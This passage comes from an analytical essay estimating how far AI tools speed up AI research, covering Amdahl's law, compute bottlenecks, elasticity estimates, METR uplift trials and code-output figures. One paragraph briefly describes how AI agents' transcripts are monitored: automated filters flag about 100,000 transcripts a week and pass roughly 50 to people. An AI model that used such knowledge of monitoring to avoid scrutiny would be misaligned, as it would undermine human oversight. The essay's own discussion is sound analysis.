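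This objection is serious against a 2,000-fold speedup but much weaker against the modest speedups in the flattening scenario, because research can go twice as fast while people still do half the work.

*AI 2027* had an answer prepared. Suppose researchers spend half their time implementing experiments, and AI does nothing to speed that up. Amdahl's law caps the gain at 2. But if AI also chooses much better experiments, each one teaches more, and progress can more than double. The law can be extended to include this. If the average experiment becomes v times as informative, then:

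speedup = v / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.5, unlimited s and experiments 1.5 times as informative, the speedup is 3. The slow step takes as long as before, but researchers need to repeat it less often to make the same progress.

The critic accepted that choosing experiments well can make up for some slow steps, but doubted that it could make up for all of them. Choosing experiments is also an advanced skill, and AI would probably learn it well after learning to implement them. Until then, even a huge number of fast AIs might be worth very little because they would choose badly.

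Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments on the essay that the critic had misread the forecast. *AI 2027* defines its superhuman researcher as an AI that can do the best human researcher's whole job, including any task that would otherwise hold up the rest, so no manual step is left. Even at a task where such an AI is only as good as a person, it would work about 30 times as fast. Greenblatt thought that only compute could then limit progress, and that better choices about how to use it might ease even that limit. He estimated that the median employee of an AI company is perhaps ten times worse at using compute than the best one. An AI that surpassed the best employee by two such tenfold gaps would be 100 times better than that employee. This figure is extrapolated from a guess, and Greenblatt also thought that the forecast's speedups were too high.

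In a follow-up, *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic withdrew the objection for AIs that meet the forecast's definitions. The critic was still unsure how quickly AI would improve at messy tasks whose results are hard to check, and which activities make up AI development.

Greenblatt was right about the forecast, but the reply doesn't help much with partial automation, where people still do some of the steps. The critic's original argument still holds there, and getting around it depends on better judgement about experiments. Tadepalli's model doesn't settle how much improved judgement could achieve, because it leaves out a feedback loop driven by superhuman research judgement. In the model, an AI that chooses research directions better than any person counts only as more efficient labour on that task.

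So far, skills have arrived in the order the critic expects. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview sped it up about 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The model's record on choosing what to do next is much more mixed.

### What people still do

Anthropic has since made the kind of list the critic asked for. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 internal records and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI do each kind of work, and a separate instance graded how automated it was. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude was leading about 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It was at least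 collaborating on more than 90 percent, but it did none of the work entirely by itself. Anthropic published only these totals, so outsiders can't see which tasks are least automated. The totals also depend on Claude's grading of how much of the work Claude does.

It would be a mistake to put 26 percent into Amdahl's formula as the automated share. If only full autonomy counted, the share would be zero and there would be no speedup at all, although Claude plainly saves people time on work that they do together. A better approach gives each group of tasks its own speedup. Suppose AI makes the 26 percent that it leads 10 times as fast, another 64 percent twice as fast, and the last 10 percent no faster:

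speedup = 1 / (0.26/10 + 0.64/2 + 0.10/1) = 2.2

The individual speedups are invented, but the calculation shows where the gains would come from. The total speedup would rise to 2.9 if the shared tasks went three times as fast instead of twice, but only to 2.4 if AI did the tasks it leads instantly.

Research judgement, from choosing problems to recognising dead ends, is the task people most often describe as still human. To test models' judgement, Anthropic found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestion from Anthropic's best model 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

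These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If a single model scored 64 percent on weak moments and 20 percent on strong ones, it would win more than half the time only if over two-thirds of all moments were weak. So the result supports asking the model for advice, especially when a project seems stuck, but not letting it make the decisions. Such advice may already be making experiments somewhat more informative.

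AI has also run a whole project with little human judgement. Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent a week on it and closed about 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A clear score removes much of the need for judgement, and many research questions don't have one.

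Anthropic also thinks that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well, rather than from rare flashes of insight. Anthropic suggests that setting the direction of research may be a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share were 5 percent, and everything else took people no time, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to 20 times.

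**Verification** makes that limit hard to reach, because someone has to check the work AI does. If checking a piece of work takes a tenth of the time that doing it would have taken, AI can speed it up at most tenfold, however quickly it produces the work. With 95 percent of research automated, this lowers the maximum overall speedup from 20 times to 6.9 times. The amount of checking also grows with output, unlike direction-setting.

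There is fairly good evidence that reviewing agents' work already slows people down. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Employees have responded by building tools to see what the agents are doing and by monitoring the agents' work as a whole, which saves reading but creates new work for people.

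AI can take over part of the checking. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code, and the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. Safety monitoring already depends heavily on automatic filters. IT之家 reports that one system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to people. A similar arrangement could speed up the checking of research results, but people would have to trust the filter, and a wrong result that gets through could cause errors in the projects that build on it.

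**Coordination** has the thinnest evidence. *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* (Hale, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff are spending more time in meetings. We would expect this from Amdahl's law. If meetings take 10 percent of a project's time and AI makes everything else three times as fast, meetings take up 25 percent of the week, even though each project needs no more of them than before. But meetings also multiply when a company grows, so the trend alone doesn't prove that coordination is holding research back. A more direct sign is that Anthropic's employees, working with Claude, now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, and people still have to agree on which ones to drop.

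## How far does a limited supply of compute for experiments cap the gain?

The ceilings in Tadepalli's model are based only on labour, but a laboratory also needs chips to test the ideas that labour produces. Tadepalli warns that experiment compute could be a strong complement to labour, and leaves a full account of compute to later work. If a shortage of experiments limits research, people who work four times as fast may spend more of their day waiting for chips.

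### Labour and experiment compute in one formula

The formula that combines tasks can also combine labour, L, and experiment compute, K, into research effort, F. The weight a sets how much labour matters relative to compute:

F = [ a L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) K^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 1 the formula is undefined with these exponents, so it is replaced by its limit, F = L^a K^(1−a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort at any σ, so σ matters only when one input grows faster than the other.

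In this example, labour (L) and compute (K) both start at 1 and have equal weights. If labour quadruples and σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, and research effort rises to 1 / (0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5) = 1.6. The table shows the same calculation for other values, with compute fixed throughout.

| σ | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 2.5 | 50.5 | No limit |
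| 1 | 2 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whenever σ is below 1, extra labour can multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)), assuming equal weights. At σ = 0.5, the most it can do is double research effort, but four times the labour still raises it by 60 percent. The value of σ is therefore decisive for forecasts in which AI labour grows a thousandfold. It matters much less for the modest uplifts in the flattening scenario, unless it is close to 0.

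### From researcher uplift to software speedup

At σ = 1 the formula gives a handy rule. If AI assistance makes people U times as productive and experiment compute stays the same, research effort grows by a factor of:

(U L)^a K^(1−a) / (L^a K^(1−a)) = U^a

If software progress at a given moment is proportional to research effort, the immediate software speedup, before easy discoveries run out, is the researcher uplift raised to the exponent on labour. Redwood Research's version starts from a similar premise, that AI research would go X times as fast if people and experiment compute both became X times as fast.

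The rule is exact only at σ = 1 but is a fair approximation for small uplifts. With equal weights, it gives a speedup of 1.41 for an uplift of 2, while the full formula gives 1.33 at σ = 0.5 and 1.5 for perfect substitutes.

The exponent makes a large difference. Ryan Greenblatt's best guess is 0.55, but Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

| Labour's exponent | Software speedup at an uplift of 2 | Software speedup at an uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double software progress |
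|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.55 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

The exponent can be estimated from what companies buy. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company gets the most research it can for its money, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. Otherwise the company could do more research by moving a dollar from one input to the other. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds. Labour's exponent would then be one-third, and software progress would double only at an uplift of 8. But companies don't know exactly what an extra researcher or chip is worth, so their spending shares reflect their beliefs about it. Greenblatt's 0.55 is also a judgement, and no one has measured the exponent directly.

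At the far end of the range, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on experiment compute alone. Labour's exponent is then 0, so AI assistance does not speed up software progress. The paper makes this assumption partly for simplicity, and it also considers a version with human labour.

Holding compute fixed isolates the effect of AI assistance, but compute is growing fast. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. With an exponent of 0.45 for compute, Kwa calculates that tripling compute raises research effort about 1.6-fold. If compute grew eightfold in two years while uplift reached 3.5, research effort would rise 5.1-fold, with only a factor of 2 coming from AI assistance. Some of the added effort would go into keeping progress steady as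 new ideas become harder to find.

### Where the compute goes

OpenAI's spending gives some idea of how much laboratories value experiments. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024 and recorded $1 billion for research compute, a cost that it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which makes the full research cost $2 billion, and put the total for research and development compute at about $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of that total (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

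The estimate is rough, but its errors are unlikely to change the conclusion. GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive of these models, used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even at the top of all three ranges, it would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the total. Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 22.6 percent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai.

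No company would spend so much on experiments if it could replace them cheaply with more thinking. But such a large budget leaves room for savings. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more during experiments than during final training runs, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. AI agents can help with all three. If they saved a fifth of the compute that doesn't go into final runs, they would free nearly twice as much as the final runs use.

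AI labour also takes up compute. The share of research compute that OpenAI uses for internal coding inference has risen 100-fold, so agents may now compete with experiments for chips. Suppose a laboratory moves 30 percent of its experiment compute to agents that give its people an uplift of 4. By Greenblatt's formula, losing the compute lowers research effort by 15 percent, so the software speedup is 1.8 instead of 2.1. The laboratory still gains overall, but each further chip taken from experiments lowers research effort by more than the one before.

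### An attempt to measure σ

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how AI companies responded to changing prices. A company that buys the cheapest mix of labour and compute will choose:

K/L = [ (1−a)/a × w/r ]^σ

Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If they use only three times as much, σ is about 0.5.

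The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. That makes fewer than thirty observations, each for one company in one year. Employee counts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who don't do research. Wages come from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and for OpenAI's years as a nonprofit. Whitfill and Wu filled in the rest from job postings, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using.

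The study had no direct data on experiment compute. It took Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's models and assumed that experiments used a third as much, for every company in every year. The ratio comes from press reports on OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ in two ways. The first combines labour with raw compute, as in the formula above. The second combines labour with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. That number is proportional to experiment compute divided by training compute, so it falls if training compute grows faster than experiment compute.

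| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

When the compute input is measured as raw compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58. This makes them strong substitutes, and an uplift of 4 would raise research effort about 2.3-fold with equal weights. When the input is measured as near-frontier experiments, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the lowest value the model allows, and at 0 the same uplift would not raise research effort at all.

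The results differ so much because, relative to wages, the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it became cheaper, which buyers do when they can easily replace one input with the other. But models grew so quickly that an experiment near the frontier became more expensive, even though each operation cost less. If companies spent a growing share on experiments while their price rose, they probably can't easily replace those experiments with more labor.

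Whitfill and Wu see one reason to doubt the estimate for raw compute. If the raw-compute model were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not change σ, but it changes σ completely. This test isn't conclusive, because adding a variable can also make a faulty model worse.

The estimate for near-frontier experiments has a deeper problem, which is that the number of these experiments never changes in the data, because Whitfill and Wu set experiment compute at a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. A constant number of experiments also fits poorly with a σ of 0, which would mean that people and experiments have to come in fixed proportions. Companies would then have had no reason to hire, yet Anthropic and OpenAI doubled or tripled their staff each year from 2022 to 2024.

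If 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute went to purposes other than final training runs, as in the spending breakdown, the ratio of that compute to final training compute was closer to 9 than to the assumed third. This error wouldn't affect the estimate for raw compute if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio was the same in 2016 as in 2024.

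Better statistical methods can't do much about this. Chips became cheaper, models grew and companies hired over the same few years, so the data contain little besides one common trend. The two versions differ on whether research needs larger experiments as models grow, and we can't determine that from the data either. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

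### Ways around the limit

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) responds to a strong form of the compute objection, which applies economists' estimates of σ for labour and physical capital in the wider economy to AI research. These estimates run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights, they would limit software progress to between 2 and 100 times its present pace, however much AI labour there was. An often-cited estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing puts the limit at 5 or 6 times. Davidson thinks AI research is more flexible than a factory and that its σ is probably between 0.83 and 1.

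Davidson argues that these estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, so using them to predict what millions of AI researchers could do means extrapolating far beyond anything observed. This is convincing, but it gives little reason to discount the estimates in the flattening scenario, where they are more trustworthy because an uplift of 2 to 4 is close to the observed range. They also lower the predicted speedup less in that scenario. With equal weights, an uplift of 4 gives a speedup of 1.8 at σ = 0.7, 1.9 at σ = 0.83 and 2 at σ = 1.

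When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given capability on the same chips, so Davidson argues that the supply of experiments isn't really fixed. But better algorithms also improve the laboratory's best model. If useful experiments have to keep up with that model, efficiency gains don't increase their number, which depends only on the ratio of experiment compute to training compute. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute for ten years. On this argument, near-frontier experiments must have become rarer, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down.

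That history is good evidence against a σ near 0. It is weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because companies hired many more researchers in the same years, which may have made up for the missing experiments. Leading companies may also have avoided the decline by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

**Better choice of experiments** would get more out of each chip. Davidson expects abundant AI labour to produce better ideas, design better tests and stop unpromising runs early. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if compute is the bottleneck, running a digital researcher makes sense only if its ideas are better than the best human's, because otherwise its experiments take chips away from better ones.

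This standard is too high, since the best human researcher doesn't choose every experiment. Suppose a team has compute for ten experiments and three of them usually work. If AI helps it replace one likely failure with one likely success, the team gets a third more results from the same compute. Claude could weed out weak experiments long before it could set the research programme, since its suggestions have usually beaten the researchers' choices only where the researchers had chosen badly.

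Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee. The median answer was 6 times. If they are right, skill can make up for a large shortage of compute. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and AI in this scenario has not reached that level of skill across the whole job.

**Smaller experiments** are Davidson's most important suggestion. If a laboratory can learn what it needs from models a thousandth the size of its best one, it can run a thousand times as many experiments. Researchers already do this, and it can work for reasoning RL too. For example, Khatri and colleagues predicted the second half of a long run from the first half. The approach fails when an idea works differently at large scale.

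### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examines how often this happens. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team looked for the source of this gain by removing individual improvements from a small modern model and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including estimates for improvements they couldn't test, such as better data, still left the total under 100.

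The missing gains probably came from improvements whose benefit grows with scale. The biggest was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM in small training runs, and a twenty-ninth as much in runs that reached a lower prediction error. Extending this trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold gain from this switch alone.

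The other scale-dependent improvement was a better way to divide compute between larger models and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed a rule that gave too little weight to data, partly because they derived it from small models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. The correction makes little difference at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but by 2023 it gave about a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two improvements together account for 88 percent of the total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

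Small experiments were reliable in only some of these cases. A small test would have shown that the Transformer was better than the LSTM, but would have greatly underestimated the benefit. For the 2020 rule, small experiments gave the wrong answer, and only larger ones revealed the mistake. Most of the other improvements helped about equally at every size tested, so a small test was enough for them. AI agents could therefore find many modest improvements with little compute and still miss the rare large ones.

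Gundlach's experiments were also small. The largest model had 29 million parameters, so extending the results to 2023 means extrapolating over several orders of magnitude of compute. The total is sensitive to how well the LSTM scales, which few people have studied. The work also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. Reasoning RL may behave similarly. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the better method had a steeper slope, so its advantage grows with compute.

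If the result holds, some of what counts as software progress comes from using existing ideas in larger training runs, and faster research can't speed that part up. Suppose that part is half of software progress and new research is the other half. Doubling research effort would then make software progress only 1.5 times as fast. If training compute also stopped growing, the half that depends on scale would disappear, and doubling research effort would only restore the original pace. Slower growth in training compute would also make new scale-dependent ideas harder to find, because nobody would be running the large experiments in which they stand out.

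### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill think researchers can learn little more from existing data and should run experiments instead. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves an algorithm. Because the budgets are random, the result wouldn't depend on trends in prices, wages and model sizes.

Cunningham and colleagues propose varying labour as well. Some teams could have four times the labour, some four times the compute, some both and some neither. If quadrupling labour alone doubled a team's progress, and quadrupling compute alone did too, the weights would be equal and σ would be 1. If each instead multiplied progress by 1.6, σ would be 0.5. If the teams with extra labour gained more than the teams with extra compute, labour's exponent would be above one-half. Such a trial would be expensive with human researchers,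 so they suggest using AI labour instead. This would also be closer to the actual question, though agents may waste more compute than people do.

An even easier option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers could rule out a σ near 0, where doubling the researchers alone would add nothing. But they could hardly distinguish the other cases. With equal weights, doubling the researchers alone multiplies progress by 1.33 at σ = 0.5 and by 1.41 at σ = 1, and no manager can guess that precisely.

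Ho and Whitfill also want researchers to take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in progressively larger ones. If the ranking of the algorithms stays the same, laboratories can rely on small experiments, and compute is less of a bottleneck. They suggest similar experiments to find out how much software progress comes from better data, which past studies could not separate cleanly from better algorithms. Anyone with a modest budget can run the smaller tests, but only a few companies could check the results at full scale, because that takes a frontier training run.

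## How much faster do AI tools make researchers?

The software speedup depends on researcher uplift, which is hard to measure because nobody can come fresh to the same task twice, once with AI and once without. Randomised trials come closest to that comparison. METR has run two with experienced open-source programmers, whose work is not AI research but involves many of the same daily tasks.

### Randomised trials

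In the first trial, from February to June 2025, developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, which were much weaker than today's. Even for those tools, the trial is weak evidence about programmers in general. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates that if repeated trials varied as much as medical and economic trials do, their results could plausibly range from 55 percent less time with AI to 193 percent more. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed has held up better than the slowdown, because it shows that people can be wrong even about whether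 AI helps them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

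Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than these figures. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers leave out a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has nine 2-hour tasks on which AI saves 10 percent of the time, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to 2 hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a 2.1x speedup. If the developer submits only the nine small tasks, the measured speedup is 1.1x.

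Other problems were less serious. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by declining to take part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Developers who ran agents often worked on something else while they waited, and could not say how long the first task had taken. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure the effect reliably.

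METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

Everyone in this design has AI, so nobody can refuse to work without it, but the design measures only the gain from one model to the next. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 might make them about 2.7 times as fast. The task also suits AI unusually well because a program can time every attempt. Claude Mythos Preview had achieved its 52-fold speedup on similar work without human help.

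Weaker evidence points the other way. In June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and developers who had been using it went back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard looked at how many changes these developers merged into their projects' shared code. According to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about the study, losing the better model barely changed the number. Five model upgrades during 2026 had no reliable effect either, though starting to use a coding agent made a large difference.

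The two results are compatible. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model in METR's pilot, so these developers lost less. Changes must also pass review before merging, so if reviewers are the bottleneck, faster coding mostly lengthens the review queue. Counts of merged changes don't measure their size or value. Still, Hua's result is a reason not to multiply the gains from successive models and call the product researcher uplift.

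### What people report

Surveys cover many more people and kinds of work than the trials do. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR was sceptical that the effect was this large. Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff gave a much higher median, about 4 times, for Claude Mythos Preview.

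The answer depends heavily on how the question is worded, because people take on different work when they have AI. METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. Suppose AI lets someone finish a normal 40-hour week's work in 20 hours, an uplift of 2 on old tasks. In the remaining 20 hours, they have agents build charts and tools that would have taken 400 hours by hand. The uplift for the new mix of work is 440/40, or 11. But if the charts and tools are worth only as much as 50 hours of the old work, the uplift in value is 90/40, or 2.25.

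Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should keep most of the extra tools out of the answers. It still expects the true figure in March was somewhat below 4, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases. It is also getting harder to remember what work was like before AI. One employee said they had last written code themselves about five months earlier.

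METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey about Opus 4.6, which the company used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that the model could not automate research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was flawed, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model, but because of other evidence. A poll of 130 people largely fixes the sample size problem but doesn't make the answers better calibrated.

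The 2025 trial allows a rough correction to these estimates. Developers thought AI had made them about 1.2 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their normal speed, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.4. If Anthropic's staff were equally wrong, their estimate of 4 would fall to about 2.8, and the range in METR's survey would fall to between 1 and 1.4. However, there is no particular reason to expect the error to stay the same size. People now have more practice with AI, which should make their estimates more accurate, but they also have less recent experience of working without it.

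### Code and compute

Laboratories also have records of what their staff produce and use, which don't depend on anyone's memory. At OpenAI, for example, the share of research compute used for internal coding inference rose 100-fold. Since a share cannot exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less, and the large increase is partly due to that low base. The figure also measures compute use rather than research output, so agents that waste compute raise it as much as agents that make discoveries.

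Anthropic's figure is closer to a measure of output. The number of lines of code its contributors merged per person per day was steady from 2021 to 2024. It then rose quickly, reaching 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, but adds that it does not reward people for the number of lines they write.

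Thomas Kwa turned the figure of 8 into an estimate of researcher uplift. His argument starts from the assumption that before AI, researchers spent half their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. If the two combine with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1 and equal weights, research output is:

R = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

The amount of code produced rises 8-fold, while other output stays the same because at σ = 1 researchers have no reason to change how they divide their time. Total research output therefore rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

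### Why σ hardly matters

Kwa found that the estimate barely changes with σ, even though extra code is nearly worthless when σ is close to 0. This is because the 8-fold increase already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time.

Let h be the factor by which AI raises the code a person writes per hour, and θ the share of time that went into code before AI. A researcher who divides the day as well as possible gets an uplift of:

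U = [θ h^(σ−1) + (1−θ)]^(1/(σ−1))

The total amount of code depends on both the speed of coding and the time that people give it. It rises by a factor of:

M = h^σ × U^(1−σ)

Setting M = 8 and θ = 0.5, one can solve the two equations for h and U at any σ.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour (h) | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
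| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

When σ is low, extra code is worth little, so researchers shift their time to other work. They can still produce 8 times as much code only if AI makes coding enormously faster, which leaves most of the day for other work. When σ is high, extra code is worth more and researchers spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speedup per hour is enough to produce 8 times as much. The larger speedup therefore comes with less valuable extra code, and the uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases.

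How well the two effects cancel depends on the size of the increase. Near σ = 1, raising σ slightly changes the logarithm of the uplift at a rate of:

θ(1−θ) × ln M × (½ ln M − 1)

The last bracket is zero when ln M is 2, or when code output has risen 7.4-fold. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to that. At M = 8, raising σ by 0.1 increases the estimated uplift by only about 0.2 percent, compared with about 6 percent at M = 30. So if code output keeps climbing, the estimate will become more sensitive to σ, which no one has measured.

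At σ = 0, coding and other work are strict complements, so each unit of other work requires a fixed amount of code. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work, from half the day to the whole day, so they would need only twice as much code. Kwa rules this case out because an 8-fold increase in code would be impossible for researchers who write only the code they need. He also thinks σ is above 0.5, since he finds it plausible that AI speeds up coding less than 23-fold and that people at Anthropic still spend more than 17 percent of their time coding.

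The assumed share of time spent coding, θ, affects the estimate much more than σ does. At σ = 1, the uplift is 8^θ, which is 1.9 if coding used to take 30 percent of the time and 4.3 if it took 70 percent. The uplift is less than 2 if the share is below one-third. Kwa chose one-half because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable, so the 2.83 estimate depends on a guess, although the calculation itself is exact.

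### Is the extra code worth having?

The other weak point is that the calculation counts every line of code as equally useful. Kwa considers three main ways this could be wrong: AI may write longer code for the same purpose, people may ask for code that hardly matters, and they may spend too much time on coding.

The 2025 trial gives some evidence that AI makes code longer. Ten developers completed tasks both with and without access to AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code has become 1.83 times as long, Kwa's rough central figure, useful output per person has risen only 4.4-fold, and the uplift is 2.1. But AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times its old level. Output has since more than tripled, and Kwa doubts that newer models write much longer code than earlier ones. Even if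 the earlier rise were all padding, the remaining 3.2-fold increase would give an uplift of 1.8.

Low-value code is harder to correct for. AI probably helps most with quick scripts and least with code where a mistake would ruin a large training run. Kwa examines a case in which important code gets only a third of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If half the old code was of each kind and people still divide their coding time equally between them, an 8-fold increase in total lines means about 13.6 times as much unimportant code and 2.4 times as much important code. If the two kinds of code also combine with σ = 1, the uplift is 2.4. Correcting for longer code as well lowers it to 1.9.

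People at METR disagree about how strong the argument is. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, found a twofold uplift plausible but thought Kwa was inferring too much from a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is around 2.5-fold, and Rush thinks the argument then fails. Kwa replies that the formula already gives each additional piece of code less value than the one before. That accounts for code that is somewhat less useful than the rest, but not for code that people produce mainly because it has become easy or fun.

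The formula assumes that researchers spend each hour where it does the most for research. Suppose instead that coding has grown from half the week to three-quarters because people enjoy working with agents, halving the time left for everything else. With σ = 1, the same 8-fold increase in code then gives an uplift of only 2. However, this estimate leaves out any help AI gives with other work, which would raise the uplift.

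| Assumption | Calculation at σ = 1 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | √8 | 2.8 |
| Code is 1.83 times as long | √(8/1.83) | 2.1 |
| Code is 1.5 times as long, and half of it is worthless | √(8/3) | 1.6 |
| Coding takes three-quarters of the week instead of half | √(8 × 0.5) | 2.0 |
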